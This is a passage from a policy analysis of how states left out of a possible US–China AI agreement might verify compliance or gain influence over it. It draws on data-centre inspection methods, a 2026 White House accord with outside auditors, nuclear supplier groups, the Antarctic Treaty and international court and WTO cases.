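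Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre runs 10,000 chips for thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for. A forbidden run that needed a million chip-hours couldn't have taken place there. But if five data centres each had the same gap, they could have carried it out together. Inspectors would therefore have to check all five and account for nearly everything each one did.

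Another approach is to make large training runs physically difficult. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and tightly restrict the data that passes between groups. The company could still serve its customers from those chips but couldn't efficiently combine them to train a large model.

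Inspectors could also interview staff. Engineers know what they are building, and they can be asked about things that chips don't record, such as whether managers ordered staff to hide a project. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and note that both have strong precedents. Employees would need protection from their governments as well as their employers, which might be hard to guarantee in China and perhaps in the United States too.

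These methods are at very different stages.

| Method | Readiness, according to the two surveys |
|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now |
| Restricting data flow between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Rerunning recorded jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets |
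| Chips that report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Designing and testing one version might take less than two years |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without them. The experts the UN board consulted disagreed widely about checks built into hardware. The most optimistic thought governments could have them in production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought such checks would never be possible between rival states.

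Some of the technology has since advanced. In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia described optional software that estimates where its chips are from delays in their communication with its servers. The software is meant for the companies that own the chips, which could leave it off if they had something to hide. Access is the harder problem, and the methods that inspectors could use today are the ones that require the most of it. In early October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Neither government has announced that it will let the other inspect a data centre.

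### What rivals learn and what outsiders learn

Most research on AI verification is about how the United States and China could check each other. Effective checks would help excluded states indirectly, because each power would be less likely to cheat. But if American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre and report to Washington, an excluded state such as Kenya learns only what Washington and Beijing choose to tell it.

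New START, the lapsed US-Russian arms treaty, shows how little outsiders can learn from inspections. Between 2011 and 2020 the two countries carried out 328 inspections of each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases and exchanged detailed data twice a year. The public regularly received three useful totals for each country, but the treaty didn't allow either side to publish the other's detailed data without permission. Outsiders had no right even to the inspectors' general conclusions. When Russia stopped the inspections, other countries could only complain.

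Brazil and Argentina show that two rivals can share more. Both had secret nuclear programmes until 1991, when they agreed to mutual inspections. A joint agency sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. The two governments also let the IAEA inspect the same plants and draw its own conclusions. Mutual inspection probably helped them trust each other, and the IAEA's inspections gave other countries a reason to believe them. However, neither state had nuclear weapons, so neither was protecting a privilege that other countries lacked.

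Fairly small details of an AI agreement could determine which states learn what. The UN board describes a system in which a company would give notice before a large training run, and the data centre's owner would confirm the notice before supplying the computing power. The company would notify either its own government or an international body. Although inspectors would do the same work in either case, Indonesia might never hear about the run if the company notified the US government. If the notice went to an international body with Indonesian members, Indonesia could at least learn that a run was planned and that someone had checked it.

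The powers will be tempted to choose the first arrangement, because AI hardware is so concentrated that they need few partners. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier by reducing the number of governments that must take part. But this also means that countries without chips have no access to offer inspectors in exchange for a copy of the findings.

### Who will hear from the American auditors

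The closest thing to outside inspection of American frontier AI comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should have internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, and an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

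The auditors will report to the boards of the companies that hire them. The terms Mascellino sets out don't require them to report to Congress, the public or any foreign government. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying the companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers" confidence in the technology. A hospital in Nairobi might count as a customer, but the arrangement gives Kenya's government no role.

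An auditor who reports to a board committee can describe a security weakness candidly without revealing it to hackers, and directors can order the chief executive to act. Financial auditors usually report to the board too, but shareholders of a public company also receive the auditor's signed opinion, and a regulator can punish an auditor who signs a false one. The AI accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation by the industry.

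The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have the board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee could therefore hold its January review on time without a completed audit.

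The accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or exclude the most dangerous risks from the audit and still receive a favourable report. Her objection is sound, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

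Under an exclusive regime, excluded states would want to know whether the privileged states were keeping to limits on AI development, and even excellent audits wouldn't show that. The auditors will assess whether a company's safeguards work. They won't check whether the United States is keeping to a limit, because it has accepted none, and the six signatories include no Chinese developer. European regulators can demand information from AI companies, but that power comes from EU law, not the accord.

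The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Congress could then require the auditors to publish a summary of each report. Foreign governments could read these summaries, and the companies would give up little secrecy.

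## Whether outreach and observer seats give outsiders influence

Most governments will never inspect a great power's data centres, so they may have to settle for talking to the people who run the regime. For about thirty years, the main supplier groups have explained themselves to outsiders but rarely let them attend decision-making meetings. The members of the Antarctic Treaty did let outsiders attend in the 1980s, and this achieved more than the supplier groups' outreach has.

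### How the supplier groups work

Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology it had obtained for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group formed in 1985, after UN investigators found that materials for chemical weapons used in the Iran-Iraq war came partly from Western companies. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) followed in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, such as advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

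None of these groups rests on a treaty. The members agree by consensus on guidelines and on a list of goods to control. Each member then writes the list into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Members also warn one another about sales they have refused. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for dual-use goods, a warning might work like this:

1. Germany refuses to sell a vacuum pump to a laboratory in Nairobi and sends the other members a confidential denial notice.
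2. The laboratory orders a similar pump from Japan.
3. Japan must consult Germany before it approves the sale.

The group never decides licence applications collectively. But one German official's suspicion may count against the laboratory when it tries to buy from other member countries, and the laboratory can't answer a notice it has never seen. The Australia Group and the MTCR also discourage members from approving sales that another member has refused. Wassenaar members report refusals too, but may approve a sale without first consulting the member that refused it.

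| Group | Members | What it publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Guidelines, two control lists, joining criteria, advice on good practice | Discussions, denial notices |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU | Guidelines, five control lists, joining criteria, the factors it considers before listing an item, a yearly statement by the chair | Discussions, denial notices, most of its advice on applying the controls |
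| MTCR | 35 | Guidelines, one control list, statements after annual meetings, news of outreach visits | Discussions, information about refused sales |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Founding documents, control lists, advice on good practice, news of outreach | Discussions, members' reports on arms sales and refused exports |

A foreign government can see from the published lists exactly which pumps need a licence. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, adds that publishing the factors for listing an item helps outsiders predict what the group may control next. But the groups keep secret most of what a buyer would need to dispute a refusal. In a history of itself, the Nuclear Suppliers Group defends its closed meetings by arguing that confidentiality lets members speak frankly and so reach consensus (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic*,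 2026).

Many states outside the Australia Group also enforce versions of its control lists, which they had no part in writing. In 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Brockmann reports that most of the countries that have since set up controls use some version of the Group's lists, often by copying the EU's.

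### Thirty years of outreach

The conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 also called for more openness about nuclear export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by publishing an account of its work in 1997, when it had 34 members, and holding seminars for outsiders in Vienna that year and New York in 1999. It opened a website in 2002. In 2025 it met African governments alongside its annual meeting in South Africa.

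The Australia Group claims to contact about fifty non-members a year. It held regional meetings for Latin American states in 2017, African states in 2018 and Middle Eastern states in 2019, but Brockmann found no report of such a meeting since 2022. The group has instead invited selected outsiders to special sessions. The MTCR has sent missions to countries such as Pakistan and Singapore, though SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the regime's members had no strategy for dealing with non-members.

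In nearly all of this outreach, members explain what they have already decided rather than consult outsiders while the decision is still open. At an MTCR meeting in Oslo in June 2023, officials from nineteen members met officials from eleven non-member countries, including China and Pakistan. According to the 1540 Committee's *Information Note* (2023), the meeting aimed to inform non-members about "recent changes" to the control list, discuss technical issues and let everyone describe their own licensing systems. A Chinese engineer could have pointed out a badly drafted definition, but only after the members had adopted it.

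Questions asked at such meetings may occasionally have led to corrections, but outsiders can't tell because the groups don't publish their deliberations.

The groups also invite non-members to declare that they will follow the guidelines, a step known as adherence. It offers little to states that want influence. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's history, adherents receive "no rights or privileges", though the group considers past adherence if they later apply to join. The Australia Group offers its adherents briefings and help, but no automatic route to membership. In mid-2025 Brockmann counted six adherents to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, four to the MTCR's and one, Kazakhstan, to the Australia Group's. Albania became the Australia Group's second adherent that summer. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as "second class" membership.

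### Has an outsider ever changed a rule?

Outsiders came closest to influencing the rules in 1992. A committee of the 1990 review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had recommended that suppliers sell nuclear equipment only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been inactive since 1978, adopted that condition two years later and also began to control dual-use goods. In its official history, the group credits the committee for the change. But many members of the group had taken part in the review conference, and by 1992 inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, which gave suppliers a strong reason of their own to act. The new rules also tightened controls, which outsiders usually want loosened.

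Developing countries tried to loosen the Australia Group's controls during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argued that a country that renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspectors should be free to buy chemicals. In August 1992, shortly before the talks ended, Australia promised on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that complied with the convention. The promise helped negotiators agree on the text. The members later concluded that their controls were consistent with the convention, and kept them.

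The MTCR's members went further with a voluntary code of conduct on ballistic missiles. They prepared a draft and in 2001 agreed to open the negotiations to every state. More than ninety countries attended the second round, and at least 130 have since signed the code. According to the MTCR, however, its members separated the code from the group when they opened the talks. Outsiders could help write the code, but only members controlled the export list.

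### India's exception

India obtained far more from the Nuclear Suppliers Group than any of the countries that attended its seminars. The 1992 condition had largely shut India out of the nuclear market because India wouldn't open its weapons facilities to inspectors. In July 2005 George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade, and the United States promised to persuade the group to make an exception for India.

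India offered to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA inspection, follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The group failed to reach agreement in August 2008 because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others wanted stricter terms, including an end to trade if India tested again. American officials then pressed the reluctant governments hard, and India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed the moratorium. On September 6 the group agreed to the exception without an automatic penalty for testing.

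India had a growing market for reactors, and the Bush administration wanted it as a partner against China. Outreach briefings could not have given it either advantage. Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supplier groups have sent missions to Pakistan and invited its officials to meetings, yet it has received no exception like India's. The comparison is imperfect because a Pakistani scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

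The 2008 decision also gave India something close to a right to be consulted. It asked the group's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, including proposed ones, and to report the results to the members. But the members could still disregard India's objections. In 2011 they barred sales of equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they kept the rule despite India's objection.

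In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Pakistan followed within days. Neither was admitted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, attributes both refusals to the applicants not having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the group's published criteria list treaty membership as only one of several factors to consider, so members could have admitted India if they had all wanted to. China led the opposition. India has since joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, none of which includes China. American support was evidently enough to get India into a group unless a determined rival had a vote there.

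### China takes the complaint to the General Assembly

China has challenged the supplier groups at the UN, although it belongs to one of them. In 2021 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology, complaining in the text that export controls were unduly restricting developing countries. Seventy-eight states voted for it. Later versions won 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to SIPRI (2024). The Assembly adopted a fourth version in early December 2026. Xinhua quoted China's foreign ministry as saying it had passed with a high vote, but gave no figures.

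The demand for a place in the groups weakened as support grew. The 2022 text called for the groups to be "open to participation by all states", while the 2024 text called only for them to be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". But the 2024 text was harsher about the controls themselves and accused suppliers of using the groups for unlawful coercion.

Some of the groups' own members share the complaint. Brazil abstained in 2022 but voted in favour in 2024, when it was the outgoing chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR. India, once the chief target of nuclear controls, abstained on the first three resolutions.

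SIPRI found few if any signs that these votes had affected the groups' substantive work. The groups' representatives did start to talk more about development, and the South African chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promised special consideration for developing countries. By contrast, any Wassenaar member can block new entries on the lists, and Russia has reportedly done so by itself, affecting the lists more than the 105 governments that voted in New York.

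The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. Western governments told the Assembly that controls affect only a small share of trade and have no measurable effect on development. They also cited studies in which countries with export controls traded more in advanced goods.

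These facts are relevant but less conclusive than the suppliers suggest. A count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to fail, and those who gave up during a long delay. Outsiders can't check the count, since the denial notices are secret. The studies may also have the causation backwards, because a country that trades heavily in advanced goods has more reason to adopt controls. On the other hand, SIPRI notes that sanctions often obstruct trade more than export controls do, so the supplier groups may be blamed for decisions that the United States or the European Union made alone.

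Suppliers could answer most of these doubts without naming any buyer. They could publish yearly totals of applications, refusals and waiting times for each recipient country, and let an outside auditor compare the totals with the notices.

### How outsiders got into the Antarctic meetings

The Antarctic Treaty reserves decisions for its consultative parties, the members whose research on the continent has earned them a vote. Until 1983 they met in private, and even treaty members without a vote couldn't attend.

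In 1982 the consultative parties began negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica. That September, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly that the continent belonged to the international community. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for a UN study at its New Delhi summit in March 1983. Later that year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got Antarctica onto the Assembly's agenda.

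The consultative parties then made several changes quite quickly:

- In September 1983 they let treaty members without a vote attend their regular meeting as observers.
- The same month they gave India and Brazil full voting rights. India had joined the treaty only in August, though it had already sent two expeditions.
- They began to send reports of their meetings to the UN and, over the next few years, to release papers they had previously kept confidential.
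- They admitted China and Uruguay as voting members in 1985. The number of consultative parties rose from 14 at the start of 1983 to 26 at the end of 1990.

Malaysia's campaign doesn't explain all of these changes. Members without a vote had their own complaints about exclusion, and the prospect of mining gave many countries a reason to start research whatever Malaysia did. The consultative parties also invited the first observers before the Assembly's debate, although they already knew it was coming.

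India's quick promotion is the strongest evidence that pressure mattered. India had tried to raise Antarctica at the UN in the 1950s and was leading the Non-Aligned Movement in 1983, so it could have led the opposition to the treaty. Once India had a vote, it had a stake in defending the treaty. The document releases are further evidence, since they directly answered the charge of secrecy and the consultative parties had shown little interest in releasing papers during the previous twenty years.

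Malaysia failed in its larger aim of replacing the treaty with a regime in which all countries would share control. From 1985 the Assembly was divided over its resolutions on Antarctica, and most treaty members refused to vote on them. The Assembly asked the consultative parties to suspend the mining talks until every country could join them, but the parties finished a mining convention in 1988. The convention collapsed the next year when Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining. Environmental campaigners and public opinion in those two countries probably contributed more to the ban than Malaysia did. Malaysia attended treaty meetings as a guest from 2002 and joined in 2011, without a vote.

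The Antarctic campaign probably achieved more than the peaceful-uses resolutions because the consultative parties needed other countries not to interfere with their arrangement. Nobody had given them authority over the continent, and any country with a suitable ship could have built a base there and ignored their rules. Suppliers, by contrast, own goods that outsiders want and can refuse to sell them whether or not anyone accepts the rules.

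Outsiders have some leverage over suppliers too. As the European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) points out, sensitive goods often pass through smaller countries, so suppliers need help from customs officers there. Those countries could ask for a say in the rules in return for their help, but one small country has little to bargain with unless others join it. Two AI powers would likewise have a reason to offer seats mainly to countries whose help they needed.

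### What makes a seat worth having

The Arctic Council, a forum that eight Arctic states set up in 1996, has two kinds of non-voting seat with very different rights. Six Indigenous organisations are "permanent participants". They sit with the governments, can propose agenda items, and have a right to full consultation before the eight states decide anything. Thirteen non-Arctic countries, including China, India and Britain, are observers. They usually speak only when the chair allows it, after everyone else, and must submit project proposals through an Arctic state or a permanent participant. They can contribute usefully to the scientific working groups, but this cannot earn them membership, which is reserved for Arctic states.

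To have influence, observers need to see proposals before the members adopt them. Officials in Oslo learned about changes to the missile list too late to affect them. If two AI powers planned to lower a limit on training runs, observers would need the draft several weeks before adoption so that their engineers could check whether the new limit would also cover a large weather model. The members could first remove details that revealed how to evade the limit.

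Observers also need a right to speak while members are still bargaining, and no single member should be able to withhold it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group invites observers only if every member agrees, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, so any government that fears an outsider's questions can keep that outsider out. A safer rule would guarantee observers time to speak and let members exclude them only from discussion of specific secret items.

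The Antarctic case suggests that a path to membership matters even more than outreach or observer seats. The consultative parties had to take India seriously because it could qualify for a vote by doing research. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also publishes membership criteria, but a single member can block a country that meets them. An AI agreement could promise a vote on its rules to any state that opened its data centres to inspectors for three years. This needn't increase the number of frontier developers, since a state could vote on the limits without gaining permission to exceed them.

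Such a path would mostly help countries that have large data centres to open. Kenya might never qualify, just as most poor countries have never been able to afford an Antarctic research programme. Kenya could also end up worse off, because once the regime admitted a country like India, the states still outside would lose the ally most able to speak for them.

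## Whether weaker states can win and enforce cases against great powers

A country that can't inspect a great power or sit in its meetings may still be able to sue it. To gain anything from the lawsuit, it needs a court with jurisdiction (authority to hear the case), a judgment in its favor, and the great power's compliance. Compliance is usually the hardest to get because international courts have no police, but many cases fail earlier because the court lacks jurisdiction.

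### Getting a great power into court

An international court can hear a case only against a state that has consented. A state can consent to a single case, or it can consent in advance by signing a treaty that sends disputes to a court. It can also make a standing declaration that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, over most of its disputes. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has such a declaration in force.

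The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The other six didn't agree to be sued, so the cases against them never began.

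In October 2016 the ICJ dismissed the remaining three cases without considering whether anyone had broken a duty to disarm. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's earlier statements had been too general to make Britain aware of the accusation. The judges split 8 to 8 on the British case, and the court's president decided it with a casting vote. A letter to London beforehand stating the accusation explicitly might have changed the result. But in February 2017 Britain amended its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented and took part.

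Other great powers have withdrawn their consent after a lawsuit. France cancelled its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 2005 the United States left a protocol that had let Mexico sue it over Mexican prisoners on death row.

### Two judgments that the losers rejected

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow its left-wing Sandinista government. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. But the declaration promised six months' notice before termination, and the judges held the United States to that promise. The United States then refused to take further part in the case and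 withdrew the declaration.

On June 27, 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. The court ordered the United States to stop and to make reparation, with the amount to be fixed later if the two countries couldn't agree. Nicaragua put its direct losses at at least $370 million. Two days before the judgment, the US House of Representatives had voted to give the contras $100 million, and the funding became law that October.

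The UN Charter lets a country that wins at the ICJ ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua went to the Council, and the United States vetoed drafts calling for compliance in July and October 1986. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but this also had no effect.

After the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, the National Assembly passed a law to protect Nicaragua's right to compensation, according to the Nicaraguan magazine Revista Envío. The new government, which needed American aid, had the law repealed and dropped the case in September 1991. The United States never paid. It had stopped mining the harbours in 1984, but that was before the judgment and after an outcry in Congress.

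The Philippines had a better route to jurisdiction when it challenged China's claims in the South China Sea in January 2013. Both countries had joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take another to arbitration without asking for its consent again. China had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries, so the Philippines asked narrower questions, such as whether a reef was large enough to generate any rights over the surrounding sea. China replied that the case was really about sovereignty and refused to take part.

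China did not take part in the case the Philippines brought against it over the South China Sea, but the tribunal went ahead. In July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, that it had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, and that it had damaged reefs by building artificial islands on them. The tribunal did not decide who owned the natural islands. China declared the ruling void. Opinio Juris' *Why China Will Ignore the UNCLOS Tribunal Judgment* (2015) had predicted this response and said China would probably get away with it.

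China has largely ignored the 2016 South China Sea ruling, which the Philippines won. In late 2016 Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, but only after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had visited Beijing and set the ruling aside. The Chinese coast guard later drove the fishermen away again, and it was still using water cannon near the shoal in 2025. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, an American research project, divided the ruling into eleven parts and found that China was complying with two.

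Fortune (2016) acknowledged that nobody could enforce the ruling but said the scale of China's defeat was hard to overstate. That was true in a limited sense, because the ruling has given other governments a legal text to cite against China, and the United States formally adopted much of its reasoning in 2020. But the ruling hasn't secured the access to the shoal that Filipino fishermen need.

### How Mauritius won a treaty that hasn't taken effect

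The Chagos Islands case went further. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026) recounts that Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Britain later evicted as many as 2,000 people so the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius couldn't sue Britain at the ICJ because Britain's declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, but it found two ways around this.

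In 2010 Britain created a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, and Mauritius challenged it under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Britain had promised Mauritius fishing rights and the eventual return of the islands in 1965, so the tribunal ruled in March 2015 that Britain had broken the convention by failing to consult Mauritius properly. But a majority found that the tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide who had sovereignty over the islands.

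Mauritius then persuaded the General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which isn't binding and so doesn't require the consent of the state concerned. In February 2019 the court said, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should leave the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly gave Britain six months to leave, but Britain let the deadline pass.

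The opinion mattered in 2021, when judges in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated Mauritius's sovereignty as settled. Britain opened negotiations the next year, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty while Britain leased back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, paying at least £120 million a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands*, the British government argued that it needed the deal partly because international courts might rule its own claim unlawful. Ministers had some reason to exaggerate that danger because they were defending an unpopular payment. Still, a permanent member of the Security Council had agreed to give up territory and cited the courts as a reason.

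The treaty isn't in force. Trump's administration had welcomed it, but in January 2026 President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during a quarrel with Europe over Greenland. The British bill to carry out the treaty ran out of time in May, and in September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain couldn't proceed without American support. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that he wanted to "recast the arrangement". Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026) reports that the two governments have promised a joint roadmap by the end of December and that Mauritius is considering further legal action if nothing happens.

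Timothy Walker argues in the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the shifting priorities of great powers by offering the lease. I think he's right, although Britain was unlikely to sign without it. The rulings helped persuade Britain to negotiate, but the United States, which was never a party to the cases, could still block the result. An excluded state that won a case against one of two AI powers might likewise be blocked by the other.

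### How often states comply

Several scholars have measured compliance with ICJ judgments, with fairly encouraging results. Colter Paulson (2004) examined fourteen final judgments since 1987, counting a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and carried out its obligations reasonably and in good faith. Compliance fell short in five of the fourteen, but he found no open defiance like the American response to the Nicaragua judgment. Aloysius Llamzon (2007) looked at more recent decisions using a looser standard, substantial compliance, and found that almost every case met it, including some in which the losing state had denied the court's jurisdiction. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams (2004) studied cases going back to the court's beginnings in the 1940s and put the compliance rate at about two-thirds.

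These figures are weak evidence about great powers. Paulson's sample begins just after the Nicaragua judgment, and many of the court's cases are boundary disputes between countries of similar strength, some brought by agreement. Permanent members of the Security Council are seldom defendants, partly because most of them have withdrawn their general consent to the court's jurisdiction or never gave it. The sample therefore favors states that accepted the court's authority, which are probably more likely to comply. Settlements bias it the other way, since governments often settle the easy disputes before judgment and leave the hardest ones to the judges.

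Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, was bluntly pessimistic. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016), he predicted the day before the South China Sea ruling that China would follow the example of other great powers and ignore it. His main claim, quoted in The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?*, was that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted a ruling when "(in their view) it infringed their sovereignty or national security interests".

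The words in brackets make the claim hard to test, because if a great power complies, one can always say that it didn't think its vital interests were involved. Rappler, a Philippine news site, replied that major powers have sometimes rejected a verdict and later complied with it. One of Allison's own examples fits this pattern. Russia seized a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship in 2013 and boycotted the case that the Netherlands brought. That November, judges ordered Russia to release the ship and the thirty people arrested. Russia freed the people under an amnesty within weeks and the ship the next year, and in 2019 it settled for €2.7 million, about half of what a tribunal had awarded. France similarly ignored a 1973 interim order to stop causing fallout in the Pacific, but announced the next year that it would test only underground.

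Allison is therefore mostly right that great powers don't promptly obey rulings in security cases. He is less right about the following five or ten years, when a great power may comply because doing so has become easier or because it wants something from the winner. Those delays are tolerable in a dispute over an island, but AI changes so quickly that an excluded state that won access to today's medical models in 2031 would gain little.

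### Why a small economy can't punish a large one

Trade law offers a fairer test because great powers can't easily avoid it. Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) consents to its dispute system when it joins. If a country loses and doesn't comply, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators cap the retaliation at roughly the value of the trade the winner is losing. Three cases show how well this remedy has worked for weaker countries.

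| Case | Retaliation allowed | Did the winner retaliate? | What the winner got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador v. European Communities, on bananas (1996) | $201.6 million a year | No | Lower European tariffs under a 2009 agreement |
| Brazil v. United States, on cotton (2002) | About $829 million for 2010 | No, but it announced a date | About $800 million in payments |
| Antigua v. United States, on gambling (2003) | $21 million a year | No | Nothing |

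Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry that served American customers. When the United States prosecuted foreign operators, Antigua complained that this broke an American promise to open the market in recreational services. Antigua won in 2005, mainly because American law appeared to let only domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, but the United States didn't change its laws.

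Antigua then claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. IELP Blog's *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007) quotes the American government as saying that this was more than three times the size of Antigua's economy. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its horse-racing market, and allowed $21 million a year.

That sum, $21 million, was about 2 percent of Antigua's economy. The American economy produced about $14.5 trillion in 2007, so it produced that much every 46 seconds. Even if Antigua had inflicted the full amount every year, few people in Washington would have noticed the loss.

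Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua more than the United States. A country's own shoppers and businesses largely pay its tariffs, and Antigua buys much of what it consumes from the United States. If a tariff doubled the price of American flour, bakers in St John's would pay more, whether they kept buying it or switched suppliers, while American millers would lose a market smaller than many American towns. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* reports that Antigua made this argument, saying that ordinary sanctions would do it great harm and barely affect the United States.

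### Retaliating against patents and copyrights

Antigua therefore asked for cross-retaliation, which means suspending obligations under a different agreement from the one the losing state broke. The United States had broken its commitments on services, so Antigua asked to suspend its own obligation to protect American intellectual property. An Antiguan website could then sell American films without paying the studios. This would cost Antigua's consumers nothing, and the studios have lobbyists in Washington who could press the government to comply. The arbitrators agreed that the circumstances justified cross-retaliation, and the WTO formally authorised it in January 2013.

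Antigua still hasn't used its right to cross-retaliate. Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, points out that cross-retaliation may give small countries more leverage but may be difficult and costly to run. Antigua would have to put a value on each copied film and stop selling when the total reached $21 million. Other countries can block the copies at their borders. The United States also called the plan piracy, and because Antigua depends on American tourists and investors, it has reason to worry about how the United States would respond.

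The United States chose to withdraw its promise on gambling instead of changing its laws. USTR, the American trade representative's office, expected this to make the dispute moot. It offered other countries new trade concessions as compensation, but Antigua blocked the change. Antigua News Room's *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult* reports the American complaint that Antigua had answered reasonable offers by demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in cash. The arbitrators had authorised retaliation rather than damages, but if Antigua couldn't safely retaliate, the ruling left it with almost nothing. By January 2025 its government thought a settlement might take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

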